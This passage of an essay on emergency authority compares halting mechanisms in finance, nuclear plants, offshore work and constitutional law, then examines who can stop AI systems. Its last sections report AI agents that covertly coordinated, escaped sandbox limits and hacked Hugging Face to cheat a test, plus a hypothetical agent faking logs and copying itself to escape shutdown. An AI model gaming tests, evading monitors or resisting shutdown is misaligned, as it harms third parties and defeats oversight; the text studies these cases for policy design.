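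From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when it went over. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already.

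Knight had no procedure for handling a serious incident. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old code too.

If the losses built up evenly, Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. A decision-maker who took 15 minutes to act would have done so only after Knight had lost about $150 million. Naming one person might still have helped, but the SEC instead emphasised that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, a named person might also have spent the first half hour looking for the cause.

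Knight had missed earlier chances to fix its controls. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading. The company fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. It already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build them. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

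### Reactor trips and stock-market circuit breakers

An automatic cut-off can act before anyone learns of the problem. Suppose that, in the worked example, a machine halts the system at every alarm and the group reviews the halt at hour 6. The expected cost is about $2.1 million, the same as when a person acts first. The machine causes more needless halts than the person, but it never misses an emergency that sets off the alarm. If only one alarm in ten is genuine, the expected cost is $1.9 million with the machine and $1.3 million with the person, because the person ignores many of the false alarms.

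Nuclear reactors have relied on automatic cut-offs for decades. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* (Lochbaum, 2013), a guide from an advocacy group, lists triggers including a sudden rise in power, low water in the reactor vessel and high pressure. Any of them causes a reactor trip, in which control rods enter the core and stop the nuclear reaction within seconds. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand.

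Engineers want to avoid both missed emergencies and needless shutdowns. In one common design, four sensors measure the reactor's water level, two in each of two channels. Either sensor can trip its own channel, which makes each channel a polyarchy, but the reactor shuts down only if both channels trip.

If each sensor made each kind of error 5 percent of the time, far more often than real sensors do, this arrangement would cause a needless trip about 1 percent of the time and miss an emergency about 0.5 percent of the time. Most broken sensors behave as if they had detected danger, so a fault is more likely to cause a needless trip than a missed emergency.

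Reactor protection systems still cause needless shutdowns. Idaho National Laboratory's *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* examined 16 of them, most of which occurred during maintenance or testing. In five cases, one channel had already tripped without anyone noticing, so the reactor shut down when something tripped the other.

Machines, like judges, can fail together. The Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey had two trip breakers, and opening either one would shut it down. According to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both breakers failed to open on February 22, 1983, because the same kind of part had jammed in each. Operators saw water levels falling and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. Investigators concentrated on the manual trip and didn't realise the automatic one had failed.

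Three days later the automatic trip failed again, and the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down. Having two identical breakers had given little protection against poor maintenance, but the manual trip worked because it also used a different mechanism to open them.

The NRC's *Issue 75* lists the changes the commission then required. Reactors of this type had to use the second mechanism in automatic trips too. Plant owners had to test their trip systems regularly and analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting. Such an analysis could have revealed the fault after the first failure.

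Stock-market circuit breakers pause trading when prices fall too far. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 percent, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The two smaller thresholds apply only until 3:25 in the afternoon. Exchanges used the 15-minute pause four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

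The short pauses do little harm when triggered by mistake because they end on their own. But a badly chosen threshold can make a crisis worse. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had closed its stock markets early on two days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the cut-off could stop them.

A circuit breaker would probably not have stopped Knight, because it responds to a fall in the whole market, while Knight was buying some shares and selling others. Knight needed a limit on its own trading. Choosing what to measure is likely to be difficult for AI cut-offs as well. Engineers can limit an agent's spending or the data it sends out, but they have no reliable way to measure whether a system is deceiving them.

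### Stop-work authority

Some workplaces let anyone order a halt, despite the unilateralist's curse. In April 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the US offshore safety regulator, BSEE, issued a rule requiring oil and gas companies to give every worker "stop work authority" (*Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, 2013). The rule's current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

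Any worker may stop a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The company must not punish them for it, and anyone they tell to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, because abandoning a job halfway can also be dangerous.

Work can resume, however, only when the one person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger is over or never existed, and someone must record that decision in writing. If several facilities are working together, one person must hold this authority over all of them. Everyone has to know who that person is at all times, including during a handover. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective.

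This arrangement accepts more needless halts to miss fewer emergencies, which is sensible if a halt usually does little harm and failing to halt could kill someone. It also protects against the curse when work restarts. If any supervisor could restart a job, the most optimistic one would decide. Under the offshore rules, a supervisor who wants to restart has to convince the person with ultimate work authority.

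Permission alone may not be enough, since riders in Somerville were also allowed to press the stop button. The offshore rules go further by making every worker responsible for stopping dangerous work. They also require companies to train new workers in the procedure and review it at every safety meeting. A junior worker may still hesitate to stop an expensive drilling operation in front of a supervisor.

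## Limits on emergency authority: triggers, scope, expiry and review

A worker who stops a drilling job by mistake usually just delays the work. Mistakes and abuses do far more harm when one person can command an army or override a regulator, so that authority needs tighter limits. The Roman Republic relied on such limits for about three centuries before they failed.

### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls normally governed Rome for one-year terms, and each could block the other. In a crisis the Senate could ask them to name a dictator, who outranked them both. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) emphasises two rules. A consul could not name himself, so he had good reason to resist the request unless the danger was real. The dictator had to leave office within six months and could not be reappointed. The dictator also depended on the Senate for money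 and could not start an offensive war. Ackerman estimates that there were about ninety dictators and says none broke the time limit.

The six-month rule may be partly a myth. A 2022 review of *Dictator*, Mark Wilson's history of the Roman dictatorship, notes that some dictators served longer. Wilson thinks the limit probably fell into disuse early, and that custom required a dictator to resign as soon as he had finished his task. Only one of the 66 dictators in the review's count tried to stay beyond his mandate. If Wilson is right, a dictator's authority ended when his task was done, a limit that works best when everyone can see that the task is done.

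The Romans enforced the limits on a dictator's scope at least once. In 363 BC they made Lucius Manlius Capitolinus dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual meant to ward off disease. He began raising troops for a war instead. His opponents forced him to resign before he could march, and prosecuted him the next year.

The rule against naming oneself was easier to evade. In 249 BC the Senate told the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had just lost a naval battle, to name a dictator. He chose a low-born subordinate, who resigned amid outrage.

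The Romans stopped appointing dictators around the end of the third century BC, partly because they had more generals in the field and partly because the nobility preferred to act collectively. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office in 82 BC after winning a civil war. An assembly passed a law making him dictator, with the task of writing laws and reorganising the state, and gave him immunity for everything he had done or would do. He resigned voluntarily once he thought he had finished.

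Julius Caesar used the Roman dictatorship to rule an empire. He held it for eleven days in 49 BC, held it again in 48, and was given a ten-year term in 46. Early in 44 BC he took it with no end date, and a group of senators killed him within weeks. Mark Antony, his former deputy, then abolished the office.

Sulla and Caesar both had armies and obtained new grants of dictatorial power without the old limits. In Wilson's account, earlier dictators could not count on a loyal army of their own, so the Senate and other officials could make them leave office.

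### Restoring an order or replacing it

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissioned dictator receives power from an existing authority and suspends parts of the constitution to save it. A sovereign dictator claims to act for the people and uses power to create a new constitution. Capitolinus was clearly a commissioned dictator. Sulla is harder to classify because he rewrote much of the constitution while claiming to restore it.

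That ambiguity makes the distinction less useful in practice, because a leader who means to replace a constitution will usually promise to restore it. It is more useful to ask who decides that there is an emergency, as the opening line of Schmitt's next book suggests: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." That person or body holds much of the power, whatever the other limits are.

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president decide when to issue emergency decrees, though parliament could demand their repeal. When parliament did so in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued the decrees again. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, he used the same article to suspend civil liberties. That decree had no end date and lasted until 1945.

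In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied Germany, Rome and other cases, and drew up eleven conditions for emergency rule. Under these conditions, the people who will hold emergency power must not decide whether to begin or end it. A government must plan how emergency rule will end before it begins, take no measures with permanent effects, and restrict rights no more than the particular crisis demands. Officials must remain answerable for everything they do.

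Hindenburg's powers did not meet the conditions about who decides. Other conditions are harder to apply because they depend on what is "necessary", which people disagree about most in a crisis.

### Triggers

Modern regulators have written much shorter grants of emergency authority. The US rule for aircraft captains, in the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, has three sentences. The rule for nuclear plants, which dates from 1983, lets operators depart from their licence when they need to do so to prevent harm. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* applies the same test to newer kinds of reactor.

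| Term | Aircraft captain | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The pilot in command | The plant's licensee, with approval from a licensed senior operator or someone more senior |
| Trigger | An emergency in flight that requires immediate action | Action is immediately needed to protect the public, and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent |
| Scope | Departing from the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires | Reasonable action that departs from licence conditions or technical specifications |
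| Expiry | No set time; the power lasts as long as the need | No set time; the power lasts as long as the need |
| Review | A written report, if the regulator asks for one | A report to the regulator within an hour |

Both triggers describe a situation that the holder has to recognise, and neither requires anyone to declare an emergency first. In January 2009 birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after it left New York. Controllers offered the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, a choice of runways, but he landed on the Hudson River without having to persuade anybody that the situation was serious enough. All 155 people on board survived.

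A captain can also fail to make the emergency clear to others. In January 1990, Avianca Flight 52 was running out of fuel after long delays near New York. Its crew asked controllers for "priority" but never declared an emergency, and the controllers did not give it emergency handling. The plane crashed on Long Island, and 73 people died.

The reactor rule also requires that no adequate lawful action be apparent and that a second person approve the departure. *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, draft guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2008), says that any licensed senior operator may give this approval, but that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available. Those managers need not hold an operator's licence or ask anyone who does. Some plants already required both the senior operator and the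 manager to agree, and the commission said they could keep this stricter procedure.

This is the reverse of the wildfire rule, under which a senior manager without the right qualification cannot take over from an engine captain. The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 shows a risk of letting rank decide. The plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, was pumping seawater into an overheating reactor when a senior company official told him to stop because the prime minister's office had not yet approved it. Yoshida quietly told his staff to keep pumping, then pretended during a video conference to order them to stop.

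Triggers for national emergencies are much looser. The US International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and the president decides whether one exists. President Joe Biden used that phrase about a military coup in Burma in 2021 (Federation of American Scientists, 2021). By June 2025, Donald Trump's emergencies included the southern border, energy and the economy, according to the US broadcaster NPR (Lonsdorf, *President Trump is declaring national emergencies faster than any other president*, 2025).

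Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) applies this warning to Trump. A president who cannot get a policy through Congress may have a strong reason to claim there is an emergency, whereas a captain has little reason to invent an engine failure.

### Scope

Jackson wrote his warning in a case about the scope of presidential power. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize them, and he returned the mills to their owners.

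Courts took much longer to stop Trump's emergency tariffs. He announced the first in February 2025 under the economic powers act, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. Lower courts ruled against him that year, but the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling invalidated two sets of tariffs, one of them on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

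The Court enforced the limit, but only after importers had paid the tariffs for about a year. It ruled only on what the president could do in an emergency, not on whether there was one. Trump had declared another emergency over Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that sent it oil. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, he dropped those tariffs after the ruling but left the emergency in effect.

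A drafter can reduce such delays by listing the permitted acts. The word "regulate" led to a year of litigation that "freeze bank accounts" would have avoided. But a list may omit the one act that a new kind of crisis requires, which is why the aviation and reactor rules describe a purpose and let the holder of the authority choose the means. An engineer with authority over an AI system might have a short list of permitted acts for the first hour and need someone else's approval for anything beyond it.

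### Expiry

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president must declare an emergency publicly and state which special powers he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. GlyphSignal's *National Emergencies Act* puts the number of available powers at 137.

Renewing national emergencies has become routine. Little (2025) notes that the United States has been in a continuous state of emergency since November 1979, when Jimmy Carter declared one in response to the seizure of American hostages in Iran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, including in November 2025 (Brennan Center, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*). The stated reason for renewing the September 2001 emergency in 2024 was that "the terrorist threat continues" (CounselStack, *Declarations of Future National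 Emergencies*).

The number of emergencies in force has also grown. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reported at least 30 in February 2019. FAS counted 38 two years later, and Little counted about 40 in January 2025. The total was probably about 50 by that July. Surf Wiki's *List of national emergencies in the United States* gives 51, although its figures of 90 declared and 42 expired would leave 48. Most of these emergencies freeze the property of particular foreigners, so the count overstates how much emergency powers affect American life. But it does show that a one-year limit has little effect when the president can extend an emergency by signing a notice.

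The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by simple majorities, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way without passing a law, which a president can veto. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply, so ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

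In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds needed. The procedure worked in April 2023, when Biden signed Congress's resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, but he had already planned to let it end a month later.

House leaders have also found a way to avoid such votes. The act requires a vote within a set number of days, so in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count toward that deadline for resolutions against some of the tariff emergencies.

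Ackerman proposes making renewal harder each time. The executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent of the votes, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. After about seven months, a little over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency, whereas under current American law just over a third of one house can keep it going.

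Ackerman expects the rising threshold to change behaviour from the start, because a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use the powers mildly. The threshold would also tempt the president to hide abuses, so Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees. He compares his proposal with the system in Israel, where parliament can renew an emergency every year by simple majority. Israel had been in a state of emergency since its founding in 1948.

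Under this scheme, a determined minority could end an emergency that was still real, or demand favours for its votes. Ackerman designed the scheme for detention after terrorist attacks, where he thinks the greater danger is that emergency powers become normal. It would suit sanctions badly, because Congress would have to hold about 300 renewal votes a year to maintain 50 emergencies. That might lead Congress to put long-running sanctions into ordinary law, where they arguably belong.

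Putting emergency powers into ordinary law can also defeat the purpose of expiry. France declared an emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later. *Permanent Emergency*, a study of constitutional design, describes how parliament made several emergency police powers permanent just before they expired, including powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship.

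### Can legal limits bind at all?

Some legal scholars doubt that emergency powers belong in law. Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), argues that once the law permits extreme measures, officials come to treat them as normal. He would keep the ordinary rules intact and accept that an official may sometimes break them to prevent a disaster. The official would then have to admit it publicly, and the public would decide whether to punish the official or approve the act, for instance through a pardon or an election.

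Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861. After the Civil War began, he let the army hold people without bringing them before a judge, although many thought only Congress could allow that. He defended the decision to Congress in July, and in 1863 Congress passed a law authorising such detentions and protecting the officials who had carried them out.

But Gross's scheme depends on people disclosing their own rule-breaking, which they have strong reasons to hide. After September 2001 George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretaps without the warrants that a 1978 law required, and the public found out only when a newspaper reported it in 2005. The scheme also requires a lot of courage from junior staff. An engineer might well leave an AI model running if halting it meant breaking company rules and hoping for forgiveness later.

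Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are more sceptical, arguing in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that legal limits do little to restrain a modern president in a crisis. Legislators and judges know less than the executive and move more slowly, so they defer at first, and by the time they feel able to object, the executive has already acted. They think politics restrains presidents instead, because a president who loses the public's trust cannot get much done.

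The Covid-19 pandemic let scholars study limits on emergency authority in many countries at once. *The Bound Executive* found that courts insisted on proper procedure, reviewed restrictions on rights, and in some cases ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures supervised the response and wrote new laws, and local governments pushed back against national governments.

These findings count against the claim that law hardly matters, but judges had time to act because the pandemic lasted for years. Posner and Vermeule's argument is much stronger for an emergency that is over in an hour. A limit on authority in such an emergency has to work without a judge, as the coded locks on nuclear weapons do.

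The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report in *State of Emergency* that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency rules, and that half of the governments with such rules used them in the pandemic. Governments declare more emergencies when the constitution makes it easier, and Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found signs that even governments that took power in military coups observe constitutional limits.

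Many governments also break the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and violations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies that responded to domestic events, there were more violations where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency, which suggests that a long list of triggers does not keep governments within the law.

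They also found more unlawful emergencies where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration. A government that expects to lose that vote may declare the emergency without holding it. The result could also be partly because a constitution with more requirements gives a government more ways to violate it.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also asked whether emergency powers save lives. They compared natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, especially the power to suspend rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use the powers for other purposes.

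That may be so, but the pattern was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If the powers themselves caused deaths, the effect should be clearest where governments activated them. Constitutions that grant sweeping powers may simply be more common in countries that handle disasters badly for other reasons. Even so, the study does not support the usual assumption that broader powers improve rescue efforts.

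### Review before, during and after the act

Reviewers can examine an emergency decision at three points, and the later they do so, the less they can change.

| When | Example | What the reviewer can still change | Records the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | A senior operator approves a departure from a reactor's licence | Whether it happens | Current readings, the rule at issue and the lawful alternatives |
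| While it continues | A judge rules on an emergency wiretap | Whether it continues | The reason for the first order, its effects so far and the case for continuing |
| Afterwards | Investigators examine an emergency landing | Penalties, compensation and future rules | Time-stamped data and messages that show what the holder knew at each moment |

Review before an action prevents the most harm, but it delays the action and, like any rule requiring two people to agree, can block the right decision. The reactor rule limits the delay by using someone who is already at the plant and knows the equipment.

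Review can follow soon after an emergency power is used, as it does in American surveillance law. The attorney general may approve an emergency wiretap for foreign intelligence without a court order, but must have a judge informed at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance ends and the government generally cannot use what it collected. Officials can act at once but gain little by inventing an emergency. A reviewer at this stage depends heavily on whoever used the power for information. Ackerman's opposition-led committees are meant to solve this problem.

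Later reviewers have more time and evidence, but they also know how things turned out. Investigators of Sullenberger's landing on the Hudson had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Some who turned back immediately reached an airport, but the attempt failed when investigators added 35 seconds for the crew to understand what had happened. Without the flight recorders, which showed what the crew knew and when, a reviewer might have concluded that Sullenberger should have turned back.

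Records can also mislead when the holder of emergency authority controls them. In 1942 General John DeWitt ordered Japanese Americans to leave the West Coast, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying. The government argued that there had been no time to examine people one by one. But DeWitt had written in his original report that nobody could separate the loyal from the disloyal, however much time they had. War Department officials had the passage rewritten and ordered the earlier copies burned. A researcher, Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, found a surviving copy in 1982, and a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction the following year.

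People can lose records by accident. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours of audio. Nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. An engineer who halts an AI agent by wiping the computers it runs on could similarly destroy the evidence. It would be better to first suspend the agent and save its logs and memory where neither the agent nor the engineer can alter them.

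## Who can stop an AI system now, and how two incidents in 2026 were decided

An engineer can suspend an AI agent and save its memory only if the agent runs on computers the engineer controls. Otherwise another organisation may have to act. Colgan and colleagues rank the options in six levels, starting with the cheapest and most precise.

### From monitoring to the power grid

| Rung | Action | Who can take it | Why it may fail |
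|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | The developer, or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system or revoke its passwords and keys | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
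| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | Officials miss one of many network paths, or lack suitable legal powers |
| 6 | Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

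Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power in cases of intermediate severity. People might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation, and the developer itself could probably switch off the model in a minor incident.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new accounts for itself. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot help because its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the computers.

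In a case like this, officials would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. If the data centre's operator refused to act, a court could order it to, but that would take time. Cutting the grid connection might achieve little because the site may have backup power. An agent that could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could issue an order would escape all of these measures.

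The ladder's earlier steps can fail if the developer is unwilling to act, if it is unable to, if the agent has compromised the developer's systems, or if people can't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. A named decision-maker inside the company would mainly help resolve disagreement. One in government might also get an unwilling developer to act, but only with legal power to give it orders. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deliberately cause all four failures, for instance by deceiving or threatening the people who would order the shutdown.

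Whoever orders a halt must also get the order to the organisation with technical control over the mechanism that would carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call this organisation the "intervention owner" and point out that it may not be the developer. The person giving the order must work out where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, and how to contact that mechanism's owner. Someone then has to check that the halt worked.

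Much of this could go into a contact list before an emergency. But when nobody knows where an agent is running, responders cannot tell which owner on the list to call. A broad shutdown is then more likely, because a precise one requires knowing where the agent is running.

### Who may give the order

The approval arrangements in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks suit decisions that can wait for a meeting. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks focus on who may approve going ahead with a model. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has company councils approve a response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

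OpenAI's automated monitors now examine models' written reasoning and page researchers and security engineers when they find dangerous behaviour, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule gives the job to whoever is on duty, much as the first qualified person at a wildfire takes command. If the person on duty is unsure, the activity stops. OpenAI is working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) also describes OpenAI's eventual aim of fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

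Governments have done more to require incident reports than to assign the power to halt an AI system. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

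The law defines such an incident fairly narrowly. The definition covers losing control of a model, or a model being stolen or tampered with, if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

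The July breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the deception category could plausibly cover it, and lawyers could dispute whether it does. European rules may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that they may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach. OpenAI had built that model only for internal research.

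SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they will respond to critical incidents, but it gives no state official the power to halt a model. According to R&D World, a federal executive order provides for government review up to 30 days before a model's release, but companies can choose whether to submit their models. Developers have no obligation to keep a way of shutting their models off, according to the office of Rep. Lieu, who has proposed a law that would change this.

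President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026, after meeting leaders of the largest AI companies the previous week, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a consultative role for the task force, which will reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its leaders may have other powers through their own agencies, but the announcement alone gives the task force no new power over private companies.

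It is also not entirely clear who leads the task force. Fortune names Clayton, the director of national intelligence, while *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will both head it. If the government wants the task force to handle emergencies, it should settle who is in charge before the first one, to avoid the kind of confusion that followed Hurricane Katrina.

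### June 2026: a halt by export control

The government had already shown in June that it could get a model switched off within hours without a law written for the purpose. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models, launched days before. The company disabled both models for everyone late that night, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

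The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the company cut off access for everyone because it is hard to restrict access by nationality.

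A national security concern prompted the order. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, says the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5. The White House worried that China could gain access. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether this was a real emergency or a false alarm, because that depends on what the jailbreak allowed people to do and how easily Anthropic could have fixed it.

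The scope of the order fitted this problem badly. A jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it, and the order did not affect American criminals. It did lock out foreign researchers and businesses with no interest in misusing the models, and perhaps some of the Anthropic engineers best able to repair them. Anthropic's wider suspension kept American criminals out, but only by cutting off every other American customer too.

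The controls lasted 18 days. In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer, Anthropic announced on June 30 that the Commerce Department had lifted them and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The department had both imposed the controls and decided when to end them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such controls, exempts them from the general law under which companies challenge federal agencies in court, so Anthropic would have had few grounds for a lawsuit.

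In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order was fast, but it relied on a power meant for a different purpose, and there was no public standard for when a model is dangerous enough to halt.

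It also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company controlled the models and knew how to disable them, so nobody had to find a data centre or cut its power. The government got a developer to take the third step on the ladder, and the three later steps were not used. The case provides little evidence of what officials could do if a developer refused, or if an agent were running where its developer could not reach it.

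### July 2026: the breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents reached places the company was not monitoring. Its researchers were using a test called ExploitGym to find out how well unreleased models could hack, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents worked out how to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

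The table follows the decisions people made, mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to agents using the message board during a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
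| July 5 | An internal service had failed, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access | They took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | The security fixes were in place | OpenAI approved restarting the tests |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detected a break-in | It closed the entry points and replaced stolen passwords and keys |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity | Responders began an investigation |
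| July 19, 17:37 | Responders had connected the activity to ExploitGym | They began stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in | It told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI tools helped its staff pick out the intrusion from routine security warnings. The staff also tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack data because they could not tell defenders from attackers. The staff instead ran an open-weight model on their own computers. A halt order that disabled the models defenders rely on could cause a similar problem, so responders need a tested alternative.

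Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not shut down the agents attacking them, and on July 16 it still did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI could shut down the agents but did not know they were attacking anyone.

On July 11 and 12, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later reconstruction, in which the last recovered action took place at 14:14 on July 13. OpenAI's alert came almost six days later, on July 19, so any decision that followed it came too late to protect Hugging Face.

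The attack had already been interrupted at about 01:30 on July 12, when many of the agents, including several that had been coordinating the others, stopped running at the same moment. In the web version of their report, which Redwood Research published, the investigators say that an outside process probably killed these agents, but they did not learn what it was. OpenAI's timeline records no decision to stop them. Other agents carried on and copied some of Hugging Face's source code the next day.

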